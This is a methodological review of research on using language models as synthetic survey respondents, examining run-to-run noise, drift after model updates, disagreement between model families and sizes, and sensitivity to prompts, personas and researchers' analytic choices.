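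The three numbers are still useful for comparing one subject with another. If replies vary independently, the distance after n calls is roughly proportional to √(1/n − 1/20). Product replies reached the threshold at call 17 and travel replies at call 8, which suggests that single product replies were about three times as far from their own average as single travel replies were from theirs. One reply may therefore be enough to summarize a model's preferences among airports reasonably well, but not its preferences among kitchen appliances.

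### A small model that disagrees with itself

The difference between model sizes is much larger. Huang and colleagues report a mean run-to-run divergence of 0.483 for the 8B model, 0.171 for the 70B model and 0.152 for the 405B model. The 8B model's divergence is 70 percent of the maximum, so it does not fit their description of all the models they studied as consistent with themselves, though the two larger Llama models do.

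The study labels these figures as divergences but uses distances elsewhere, so they may be distances. If so, 0.483 corresponds to a divergence of 0.23. Either way, the 8B model is far noisier than the other two.

Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between models. The 8B model diverged from the 70B model by 0.474 and from the 405B model by 0.501. If the run-to-run figure is in the same unit, two replies from the 8B model differ about as much as one of its replies differs from another model's. If the figure is instead a distance, noise still equals about half of the measured disagreement. The comparisons across personas appear to use one reply each, so none of this noise was averaged out.

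### Temperature

Huang and colleagues tested whether temperature affects how much replies vary, using ten settings from 0.1 to 1.0. They used three airports and two personas, with ten replies for each combination at each setting, or 600 calls in all. The Jaccard index for the top five fell from 0.93 at temperature 0.2 to a low of 0.77 at 0.8, then rose to 0.81 at 1.0. Over the same range, the number of different airports rose from 33 to 42, and the share of probability in the top five fell from 54 to 49 percent.

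These changes are modest for such a wide range of settings. This might be expected, because a higher temperature does not directly flatten verbalised distributions. The index of 0.93 is well above the 0.72 from the main runs at the same temperature, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The sweep may have compared running averages, which would make single replies look more stable than they are.

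Identical prompts produced different replies even at temperature zero, which should make the replies identical. Over 20 calls, the 70B model named 27 different airports from Indianapolis at temperature zero and 32 at temperature 0.2. The 8B model named 100 at both settings, which suggests that temperature contributes little to its inconsistency.

Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the arithmetic of graphics processors. These chips round numbers as they calculate, so the total of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of addition, which can change with how the hardware divides the work. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so in a long list of airports, one change can affect many later entries.

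Other studies have found that a model's replies can vary even at temperature zero. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used this setting and models without internet access, and the replies still fluctuated from day to day. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites a finding by Atıl and colleagues that a model's accuracy could vary by up to 15 percent between runs at temperature zero.

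### The same prompt months later

All of the airport runs rely on the assumption that the model stays the same. But companies often update a model without changing its name, and a repeat then measures the effect of the update as well as the noise.

In an early demonstration, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, personas based on people in the ANES. Each synthetic respondent rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers ran one version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, between the second and third runs.

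They then fitted a straight line to predict the later ratings from the April ones. Identical ratings would have given a slope of 1. In June the slope was 0.93, which they could not distinguish from the result of resampling the April data. In July it was 0.75, with an intercept of 19, so on average a rating of 10 in April became 26.5 in July, and a rating of 90 became 86.5. The model rated the groups it had scored lowest much more warmly than before, while its highest ratings hardly changed.

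Bisbee and colleagues could not tell what had caused the change, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had altered. Researchers could repeat the original study only until September 2023, when the older version became unavailable. An open-weight model avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy, but Bisbee and colleagues point out that running one takes scarce hardware and more programming skill.

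### Updates and unexplained changes since then

Cen and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the US election almost every day from July to November 2024. They used an embedding model to measure how far each reply was in meaning from the same language model's average reply to that question. The replies shifted abruptly on three dates. One shift, at the start of October, affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI switching to a newer version under that name.

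The shifts on 3 and 24 September have no known explanation. The earlier one appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a single company's update is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers' own set-up could have changed that day, although they do not identify any change. The replies they quote from before and after 3 September say much the same thing in slightly different words, so the preferences that a survey would record may not have shifted.

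Vasilyev measured changes in numerical ratings instead. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. The chatbots gave their own judgments without personas, so the results apply only indirectly to silicon samples.

When a model rated the same action twice on the same day, its two ratings differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini models, and by 0.55 for Mistral's. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev thinks this is mostly because he changed the order of the actions each day but kept it the same for both runs on a given day. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. After 25 days, the Claude and Gemini models were still closer to their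 own earlier ratings than to those of another company's model on the same day.

Mistral was an exception because its service changed partway through. On 27 September, the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat interface, where the main change a user saw was a renamed option. Average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, the ratings became milder, and the comments on the actions became about three times as long.

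The other two changes he found were harder to notice. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were also 16 percent longer, and it gave ratings of zero about twice as often. This suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings on five days in the week before its successor was released. Its share of zero ratings rose to 8 percent at one setting and 14 percent at another, compared with at most 2.5 percent on other days. Vasilyev selected those five days after looking at the data, and choosing days this way tends to exaggerate a difference. But when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. He found no documented cause for the change.

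Repeating a prompt 20 times in one afternoon would not have revealed any of these changes. Many researchers use a programming interface where they can request a dated version of a model, which should prevent some of the changes but may not prevent all of them. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a fixed version with fixed settings always draws its answers from the same distribution. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, researchers usually can't collect the answers a chatbot would have given last month, so they have to monitor models continuously if they want a record.

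The size of the drift varies. According to Vasilyev's summary, *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) found that the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved slightly to the right over 36 weeks, often when a company released a new model. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which used 200,000 personas, reports that version updates in the Llama family had little effect on how widely the answers spread across the political spectrum. Individual personas could still have changed position, since the overall spread can stay the same when they do.

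### Why narrow answers repeat well

A model can also be stable because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of a group support a policy, and a model answers "yes" 97 percent of the time when responding as its members. The share of "yes" answers in a sample of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of a "yes". With 100 answers, that is 1.7 percentage points for the model and 4.9 for a random sample of real people. The model's result would vary about a third as much as the human survey's, but it would be 37 points too high. A model that always answers "yes" has no run-to-run noise. The single-choice pilot in the airport study, with 300 identical replies, was perfectly repeatable in this sense.

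Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security*, ran six models ten times each on a survey of people who monitor computer networks for attacks. The models were consistent from run to run, but their answers varied less than the experts' and clustered towards the middle of the scale. One part of the comparison involved only six human experts, so it gives a poor estimate of how much the models and experts differ.

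Bisbee and colleagues found the same lack of variety using a far larger human sample of 7,530 ANES respondents. ChatGPT's average rating of every group fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but its ratings varied much less between respondents, especially for racial and religious groups. Of the coefficients relating ratings to traits such as age, education and party, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

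Too little variety in synthetic respondents' answers can mislead researchers who use them to plan a survey of real people. Bisbee and colleagues considered a study of whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. They measured this preference as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among ANES respondents and 16.1 among synthetic ones. ChatGPT also exaggerated the increase since 2012, giving 12.5 points instead of 7.8.

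The required sample size depends on the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the increase, so the two errors multiply. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, a study would need 129 people based on the ANES figures, or 16 based on the ChatGPT figures. If the ANES figures are right, a study with 16 people would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting the increase.

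## How far answers differ between model families and sizes

In the airport study, Huang and colleagues gave 20 personas to Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models disagreed widely about where the same traveller would go. Averaged over the personas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.36 between the 70B and 405B models, 0.47 between the 70B and 8B models, and 0.50 between the 405B and 8B models, with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.05.

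Dividing the divergence by ln 2 gives a lower bound on the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. At least 52 percent of the probability would have to move to other airports to make the two larger models' distributions match, and at least 72 percent to match those of the largest and smallest models.

The 70B and 405B models had the same favourite destination for six of the 20 personas (30 percent), the 405B and 8B models for four (20 percent), and the 70B and 8B models for one (5 percent). The margin of error on the 30 percent is 20 percentage points.

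The study also reports "agreement at 5" of 0.08 to 0.12, which it defines as the proportion of cases in which two models have identical top fives. The values can't be such proportions, because with 20 personas any proportion would be a multiple of 0.05, and according to a figure caption the 70B and 405B models never had the same top five. The 0.12 appears in that caption as a "mean top-5 overlap". The two lists typically share about one airport if this is a Jaccard index, or an average of 0.6 airports if it is the shared fraction of five.

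Both results are far above chance if chance means drawing from all 300 airports, where two random top fives would share 0.08 airports on average. But the 70B model named only 46 airports across all 20 personas, and two random top fives from those 46 would share 0.54 on average. The two models may therefore agree on which airports are plausible destinations but agree little on which are most likely.

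Huang and colleagues describe this overlap as an order of magnitude lower than a model's agreement with itself, but that comparison uses running averages. The overlap is about a sixth of the 70B model's self-agreement on single replies, which is 0.72.

### Qwen, Mistral and the effect of the protocol

For the other two families, the comparison used one prompt from Indianapolis instead of 20 personas.

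| Sizes compared | Llama (8B, 70B, 405B), 20 personas | Qwen (7B, 72B, 235B), one prompt | Mistral (7B, 24B, 46B), one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Medium and large | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Small and large | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Llama looks like an outlier in this table mostly because of the difference in method. When Huang and colleagues also compared the Llama models on a single prompt, the divergences ranged from 0.17 to 0.33, close to the ranges for Qwen and Mistral.

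The distributions also do not become steadily broader or narrower as models grow. In the Llama family, the middle-sized model named the fewest airports, both in the repeat runs from Indianapolis and across the 20 personas. Across the personas, the 8B model named 131 airports, the 70B named 46 and the 405B named 72. The smallest model also had the broadest distribution in the Mistral family, but in the Qwen family the largest model did.

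In a separate analysis, Huang and colleagues estimate that model size accounts for 46 percent of the variance in how many airports a distribution covers, but essentially none of the variance in how much probability the top five receive. These results describe only the shape of the distributions, so they would be the same if the models had named entirely different airports.

### How much of the gap is noise

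Some of the disagreement between the Llama models must be run-to-run noise, because the persona comparisons seem to use only one reply per model and persona. The parsing records for the 8B model list 477 destinations for 20 personas, or about 24 each. That is too few for 20 replies per persona, since 20 replies to a single prompt covered 100 different airports. The 70B model averaged 17.8 airports per persona, which is also typical of one of its replies.

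The 8B model's replies differ from one another about as much as they differ from those of the 70B and 405B models. The two larger models are more consistent, and the difference between them, 0.36, is roughly twice the variation within each model's own replies.

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary straight-line distance, which allows a more exact comparison. If each model's replies are treated as a cloud of points, the average squared distance between points in two different clouds equals the squared distance between the clouds' centres plus the scatter of each cloud. For two points in the same cloud, the average squared distance is twice that cloud's scatter. Subtracting half of each model's run-to-run divergence from the average divergence between the models therefore leaves the part that comes from a real difference between them.

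| Llama models | Divergence between them | Average of their run-to-run divergences | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 405B | 0.365 | 0.162 | 0.20 |
| 70B and 8B | 0.474 | 0.327 | 0.15 |
| 405B and 8B | 0.501 | 0.318 | 0.18 |

All three differences remain, but they shrink by about half or more, and the biggest is now between the two largest models. This undercuts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement grows with the gap in size, because the 8B model's apparent distance from the others comes mostly from inconsistency in its own answers.

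If the run-to-run figures are in fact distances, the remainders could be as high as 0.34 to 0.37, but they would still be nearly equal. The calculation also applies noise from one prompt to results from 20 personas, and the noise may differ between personas.

The single-prompt results for Llama, 0.17 to 0.33, are a partial check. They appear to compare averages of 20 replies, which would remove most of the noise, and they are indeed lower than the persona results.

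Noise also explains why the 8B model seems to have broad preferences. Its 20 replies averaged only 15 entries each, half as many as the 405B model's first reply, so its high total comes from variation between replies.

### Comparisons missing from the study

Huang and colleagues state that models from different families generate rather different distributions, but they give no figure for the divergence between any two families. The nine models make 36 pairs, and the tables cover only the nine within families. Measuring the other 27 could show whether Llama 70B is closer to Qwen 72B, a model of similar size from another company, or to Llama 8B. The researchers already have the replies needed, although the 24B Mistral model's altered prompt would complicate its comparisons.

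The study doesn't measure disagreement between models outside air travel either. The runs with restaurants and kitchen products tested how quickly one model's replies settled, not whether two models preferred the same restaurants or products. According to the abstract, the patterns hold across three domains, but the evidence on disagreement between models comes from only one.

Even within a family, the models differ in more than size. The 70B Llama model is version 3.3, while the other two are version 3.1. The two smaller Qwen models are from generation 2.5 and the largest is from generation 3. Mistral's "large" model is Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with 46 billion parameters that uses only 12 billion per token, half as many as the "medium" model. The largest Qwen model also uses only some of its parameters for each token, 22 billion compared with 72 billion for the medium one.

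Only two pairs, the 8B and 405B Llama 3.1 models (0.50) and the 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 models (0.14), differ in size but not in generation. Even these two results are not comparable with each other, because the protocols differed.

Huang and colleagues tested no closed models, arguing that providers process the output before returning it, which would make it hard to tell what came from the model itself. That concern matters less to a pollster, who would also receive the processed output. The omission has become more important because the strongest models at the end of 2026 are closed and all nine models in the study are several generations old.

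The researchers defend the lack of a human benchmark by arguing that models are most useful where no human data exist, as with hypothetical populations or future events, and that only the consistency of the answers can be examined in those cases. This defense does not apply to air travel, because the US government publishes passenger counts between airports. The counts are not broken down by age and education, but even a rough comparison could have shown which of the three Llama models was furthest from reality.

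The results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Among these older open-weight models, switching to another member of the same family changes the distribution of destinations more than a repeat run would, at least for the two larger Llama models, where the noise is low enough to be confident. The study does not establish how much of that change comes from size, or whether the change would be larger between families.

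### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026) avoided several of these problems in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave the same task to seven open-weight models and five closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including two pairs that differ in size but not in generation. They used no personas, so their results describe each model's default preference.

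Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by an expected return (2 to 18 percent) and a standard deviation (10 to 55 percent), which measures how much the return is likely to vary. The model had to answer A or B in a single token. To describe its choices, Buchanan and Foster used the formula

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. If β = 0, only the expected return affects the model's choice. κ measures how strongly differences in V affect the choice. The log-odds of choosing A over B are κ times the difference in V, so a model with a low κ chooses almost at random even when its β is high.

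Buchanan and Foster read the open-weight models' scores for "A" and "B" directly, using 680 pairs of portfolios. For the closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices within 400 pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because most models strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical.

| Developer | Model | Risk aversion (β) | Strength of response (κ) |
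|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B | 0.003 | 0.31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.16 |
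| Mistral | Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 |

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models preferred it every time. All 12 were also averse to risk, but the degree of aversion varied almost fourfold, enough to change their choices. For example, the formula gives equal value to a portfolio that returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 20 and one that returns 14 percent with a standard deviation of 35 when β, the degree of risk aversion, is 0.0063. Eight models have a lower β and prefer the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral prefer the safer one.

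The values of κ show that the sampling temperature can exaggerate such a split. At temperature 1, Gemma 4 would choose the riskier portfolio more than 90 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B just under half the time. At temperature zero, Gemma 4 would always choose it and Llama would never choose it, so Llama's slight preference against the riskier portfolio would look absolute.

Run-to-run noise can't explain the differences between the open-weight models, because their scores involve no random sampling. The formula also accounts for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in those scores. It fits some closed models less well, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate for that model only roughly summarizes its choices.

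Buchanan and Foster say that risk aversion varies between the major AI companies' models, but their results show almost as much variation between models from the same company. The estimates differ by a factor of about two between Meta's two models, between OpenAI's two, and between Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. Size doesn't have a consistent effect. The 70B Llama model is less risk-averse than the 8B one, GPT-4o is more risk-averse than GPT-4o mini, and the two Qwen models are about equally risk-averse.

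The strength of these preferences can depend on the other options in the list. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse, which should not have changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). Two models could therefore seem more or less alike if the same portfolios appeared in a longer list.

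### Shopping and brand choice

A similar pattern appears when models choose products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a mock online shop with eight products in each category. The models acted as shopping assistants for a typical person, not as synthetic respondents. Claude bought one Fitbit fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two bought it about 25 percent. The researchers shuffled the products' positions between trials, so page layout does not explain the gap.

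Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were all more likely to choose products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but the size of each effect differed between models. For a product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen, a rating 0.1 stars higher raised that chance to 15 percent with Claude, 16 percent with Gemini and 20 percent with GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" badge raised it to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude and 43 percent with Gemini.

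The models also differed in which positions on the page they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. In a market study with a fixed layout, these position biases would look like differences in product preference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares changed substantially and the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. Two versions of the same model can therefore differ in much the same way as models from different companies.

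In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of 100 everyday products. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it presented it as routine. But the size of the effect varied, even within a family. It was about three times as large in the 27B Gemma 3 model as in the 4B one, whereas the two largest Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smallest. A researcher who tested a "treat yourself" advertisement on synthetic shoppers would find that it increased sales with every model, but the estimates of the increase would be very different.

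*Beyond Averages* provides some of the missing evidence from outside air travel. Ten models repeated an unpublished 2010 Korean survey in which shoppers chose among three instant noodle brands under 12 promotions. The study compares each model with people, not with other models. The 72B Qwen2.5 vision model came closest to the human choices, with an average divergence of 0.014, and the 7B model from the same generation was furthest, at 0.363. The reported figures are consistent with divergence calculated using base-2 logarithms.

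These two results set a minimum for the disagreement between the models. Their square roots, 0.12 and 0.60, are the models' distances from people, so the two models must be at least 0.48 apart. Squaring that gives a divergence of at least 0.23, or 0.16 in natural units. The text-only Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes diverged by 0.14 in the airport study, so the two sizes disagreed at least as much over three brands as over 300 airports. Small size alone doesn't explain the 7B model's poor result, because an 8B model from the next Qwen generation scored 0.031.

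In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), language models also differed greatly in how closely they matched people's answers to questions about household spending. Gemma's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human answers was 2.13 bits higher than a decision model's, and Gemini Flash's was 0.89 bits higher than that same model's. This 1.24-bit gap means the two language models must have given different distributions of answers.

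Models with similar overall results can still disagree about particular groups. In surveys on personal care products by Maier and colleagues, middle-aged people were more interested in buying than younger or older people. GPT-4o reproduced both differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced the lower interest among younger people, but its simulated older people were about as interested as the middle-aged. A company deciding whether to advertise to older people could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model it used.

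### Evidence that models are alike

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that AI agents' purchases may be more uniform than people's, because leading models learn from overlapping text and have similar designs. Part of its evidence is the finding by Allouah and colleagues that agents sometimes concentrate their purchases on a few products and never buy certain others.

Each model's choices can be concentrated on a few products even when the models favor different ones. If every shopper used Claude, nearly half of all purchases in the fitness-watch test would go to one product. If shoppers were divided equally among the three models, that product's share would be about a third. Demand could be far less varied in both cases than among people, but a company that had tested only one model would misjudge which product would benefit.

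The measure also affects how similar the models look. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose which tasks to perform and found that they ranked types of question in much the same order, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. The median correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 for types of paid work. Rank correlations ignore how strongly a model prefers one option to the next, and many of the economic studies find the largest differences in that strength.

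More detailed personas may reduce the differences between models. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) gave synthetic shoppers information from real purchase records and ran them on three recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The three models were about equally good at predicting which aisles of an online grocery shop a customer would buy from next. Past orders predict a customer's next order much better than age and education predict a person's flights over a year, so each model has less to guess.

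Although equally accurate, the three models may have predicted different aisles. For most of their other tests, Kim and colleagues assigned shoppers to the three models at random and reported only the combined results, which could hide large differences between the models. In some of these tests, the models had to infer from a short description how, for example, a low-income household with children would shop. That task is much closer to what models do in a silicon sample.

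## How far answers change with the prompt and persona

Huang and colleagues conclude that answers depend more on the model than on the wording of the prompt. In the airport study, they changed one feature of the prompt at a time and measured how much the distribution of destinations shifted. The table compares these shifts with the differences between the three Llama models.

| What changed | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Comparisons |
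|---|---|---|
| Season (summer or winter) | 0.10 | 4 |
| Persona or no persona | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 298 |
| Persona's education | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 60 |
| Regional or hub departure airport | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 40 |
| Persona's age | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 24 |
| Model: 70B or 405B | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 20 |
| Model: 70B or 8B | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 20 |
| Model: 405B or 8B | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 20 |

The gap between the 8B model and the two larger ones is bigger than the effect of any change to the prompt. But the margin of error for the gap between the 70B and 405B models overlaps with those for the effects of age and departure airport, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects with 20 personas. The gaps within the Qwen and Mistral families, measured on a single prompt, were 0.14 to 0.28, less than the effect of age.

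Run-to-run noise also inflates most of these figures. Two replies from the 70B model to the same prompt differ by an average of 0.10 or 0.17, depending on which of the study's estimates is used. Adding a persona therefore changed the answers about as much as repeating the prompt. If the other comparisons used one reply per prompt, as the study's records suggest, subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.16 for age, 0.14 for departure airport and 0.09 for education. The same correction leaves 0.20 for the difference between the 70B and 405B models, so changing the model still has a slightly larger effect than changing any of these details.

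Removing the persona changes the answers less than changing its age does, probably because a prompt without a persona produces something like an average traveller, whose destinations lie between those of the young and the old.

### Rewording the question and shuffling the options

Each prompt change in the table gives the model different facts about the traveller or the trip. Huang and colleagues tested wording separately, with five paraphrases of the prompt and 15 replies to each. They also put the 300 airports in 15 random orders, with 15 replies to each.

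The results are coefficients of variation, which express a standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Across the paraphrases, the number of airports varied by 15 percent, the probability of the favourite by 14 percent and the probability of the top five by 9 percent. Shuffling the list had similar effects.

These statistics don't record which airports the model named. In a third test, Huang and colleagues changed the departure airport between Indianapolis, Los Angeles and Boston, and the probability of the model's top choice varied by 13 percent, slightly less than it did across paraphrases. Travellers from Los Angeles and Boston should have quite different destinations, so the measure evidently misses most of what matters. The study doesn't report divergence for paraphrases, so it doesn't directly compare the effect of wording with the effect of the model.

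The evidence on option order is better because Huang and colleagues also list which airports ranked highest. Chicago O'Hare was in the top five under all 15 orders, Dallas/Fort Worth under 14, Orlando under 12, Los Angeles under 11 and Denver under 10. These counts imply that two orders shared, on average, at least 3.4 of their top five airports. Llama models of different sizes shared about one, so changing the model mattered more than shuffling the list.

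Other studies have found larger effects on ordinary survey questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models personas based on respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. For two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reversed the order of the answer options. This changed 10 to 11 percent of the answers to the US questions, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they repeated the same prompt. Rewriting the persona from a bulleted list into a sentence changed about 9 percent. On the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14 percent of Sonnet's answers and 23 percent of Haiku's.

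Changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving the total the same, but they did not in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), where reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that synthetic respondents' answers vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning, and proposes a significance test designed to remain valid across wordings.

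*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared four similar instructions to answer as a consistent survey respondent and found that the wording made only a small difference to how well the models matched people. The prompts also contained half of each person's answers, which were more informative than the instruction.

### Splitting the variance between model, persona and airport

Huang and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to assess how much model size, persona and departure airport each affect the spread of the answers. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in a measurement comes from differences between groups. Suppose a researcher counts the airports in many distributions and groups the counts by model. If each model names the same number of airports every time, but that number differs between models, the correlation is 1. If knowing the model doesn't help predict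 the count, the correlation is about zero.

| What varies | Grouped by departure airport | Grouped by persona | Grouped by model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of airports | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the favourite | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.17 |
| Probability of the top five | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

Model size matters mainly for the number of airports. Apart from a small effect on the favourite's probability, persona seems to account for nothing.

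The strongly negative values for persona suggest a problem with that reading. An intraclass correlation can't fall below −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of measurements in each group. A value of −0.40 is therefore possible only if each persona contributed no more than about three distributions, probably one from each Llama model. Differences between the models would then count as variation within each persona and push the persona correlation below zero, even if personas had a considerable effect.

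The near-zero values for departure airport have a simpler explanation. Distributions from Atlanta and Indianapolis can have the same shape even though the airports in them differ.

### When a different answer is the right one

If reversing the options changes a model's answers, the change is an error, because the question is still the same. A difference between personas, however, may reflect a real difference between groups, which a survey is supposed to measure. A model that chose the same airports for 20-year-old and 70-year-old personas would be useless for studying how travel varies with age.

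Part of the effect of departure airport is unavoidable, because travellers can't fly to the airport they leave from. The 70B model assigns O'Hare about 18 percent of trips from Indianapolis. When O'Hare is the departure airport, removing it as a destination and rescaling the other options produces a divergence of 0.07 even if nothing else changes. Without data from real travellers, nobody can say how much of the 0.33 for age is a real difference and how much is stereotype or noise.

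Human data can show whether changing a persona shifts a model's answers by as much as real people's answers differ. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 language models answered 68 questions about work as Lithuanian employees whose real answers were available. The models then answered again with one field of each persona changed. Changing an ordinary employee to a manager, or the reverse, moved answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the human answers, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups.

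Changing the persona's education level moved answers by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 between humans, although the human figure depends on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing the persona's gender moved answers by 0.06, and the human data showed no detectable gender difference.

The models varied widely around these averages. The manager field increased work engagement in every model, but the increase ranged from 0.18 standard deviations in one model to 0.98 in another, a fivefold difference.

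Models usually seem to exaggerate how much a persona's traits affect political attitudes. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 percent for real Americans and up to about 67 percent for the models.

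A trait can explain a larger share of the variation because a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, or because the groups are further apart. Wider gaps were part of the explanation here. With single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times as large in Sonnet's US answers as among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) separates the two effects by measuring everything against the variance of human answers. On that scale, personas accounted for 0.62 in Gemini and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 among people.

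The Lithuanian study may have found less exaggeration because its questions were about work, where being a manager really does matter, but neither team tested this explanation. A large persona effect does not show that the answers are accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers with and without an eight-trait persona on 31 World Values Survey questions and found no clear overall improvement in accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some small groups.

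### How much a researcher's choices can change the conclusion

Anyone who builds a silicon sample must choose a model, a temperature, a prompt layout and a set of traits, and can usually defend several options for each. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) ran two studies, both with human answers for comparison, to measure how much the results depend on such choices.

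The first used 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, meaning the belief that people get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins crossed four choices:

- nine models, seven of them from OpenAI;
- four temperatures, or two levels of reasoning effort for models that have that setting instead;
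- no personal information, age and gender only, or a detailed profile;
- all the questions in one prompt, one scale per prompt, or one question per prompt.

Each of the 252 configurations produced one synthetic counterpart for every person. Cummins judged the results by whether they ranked people in the right order, reproduced the distribution of scores, and recovered the correlation between the two scales.

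No configuration ranked people well. The correlation between real and synthetic scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings. The synthetic distributions also differed more from the human ones than two random halves of the human sample differed from each other. On a scale where 1 is the full range of scores, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.19 for belief in a just world, compared with 0.05 between human halves, and 0.07 for gut feelings, compared with 0.03.

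The correlation between the scales varied most. It was 0.26 among the 85 people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the synthetic samples. Depending on the synthetic sample, a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, no relationship or a clearly negative one.

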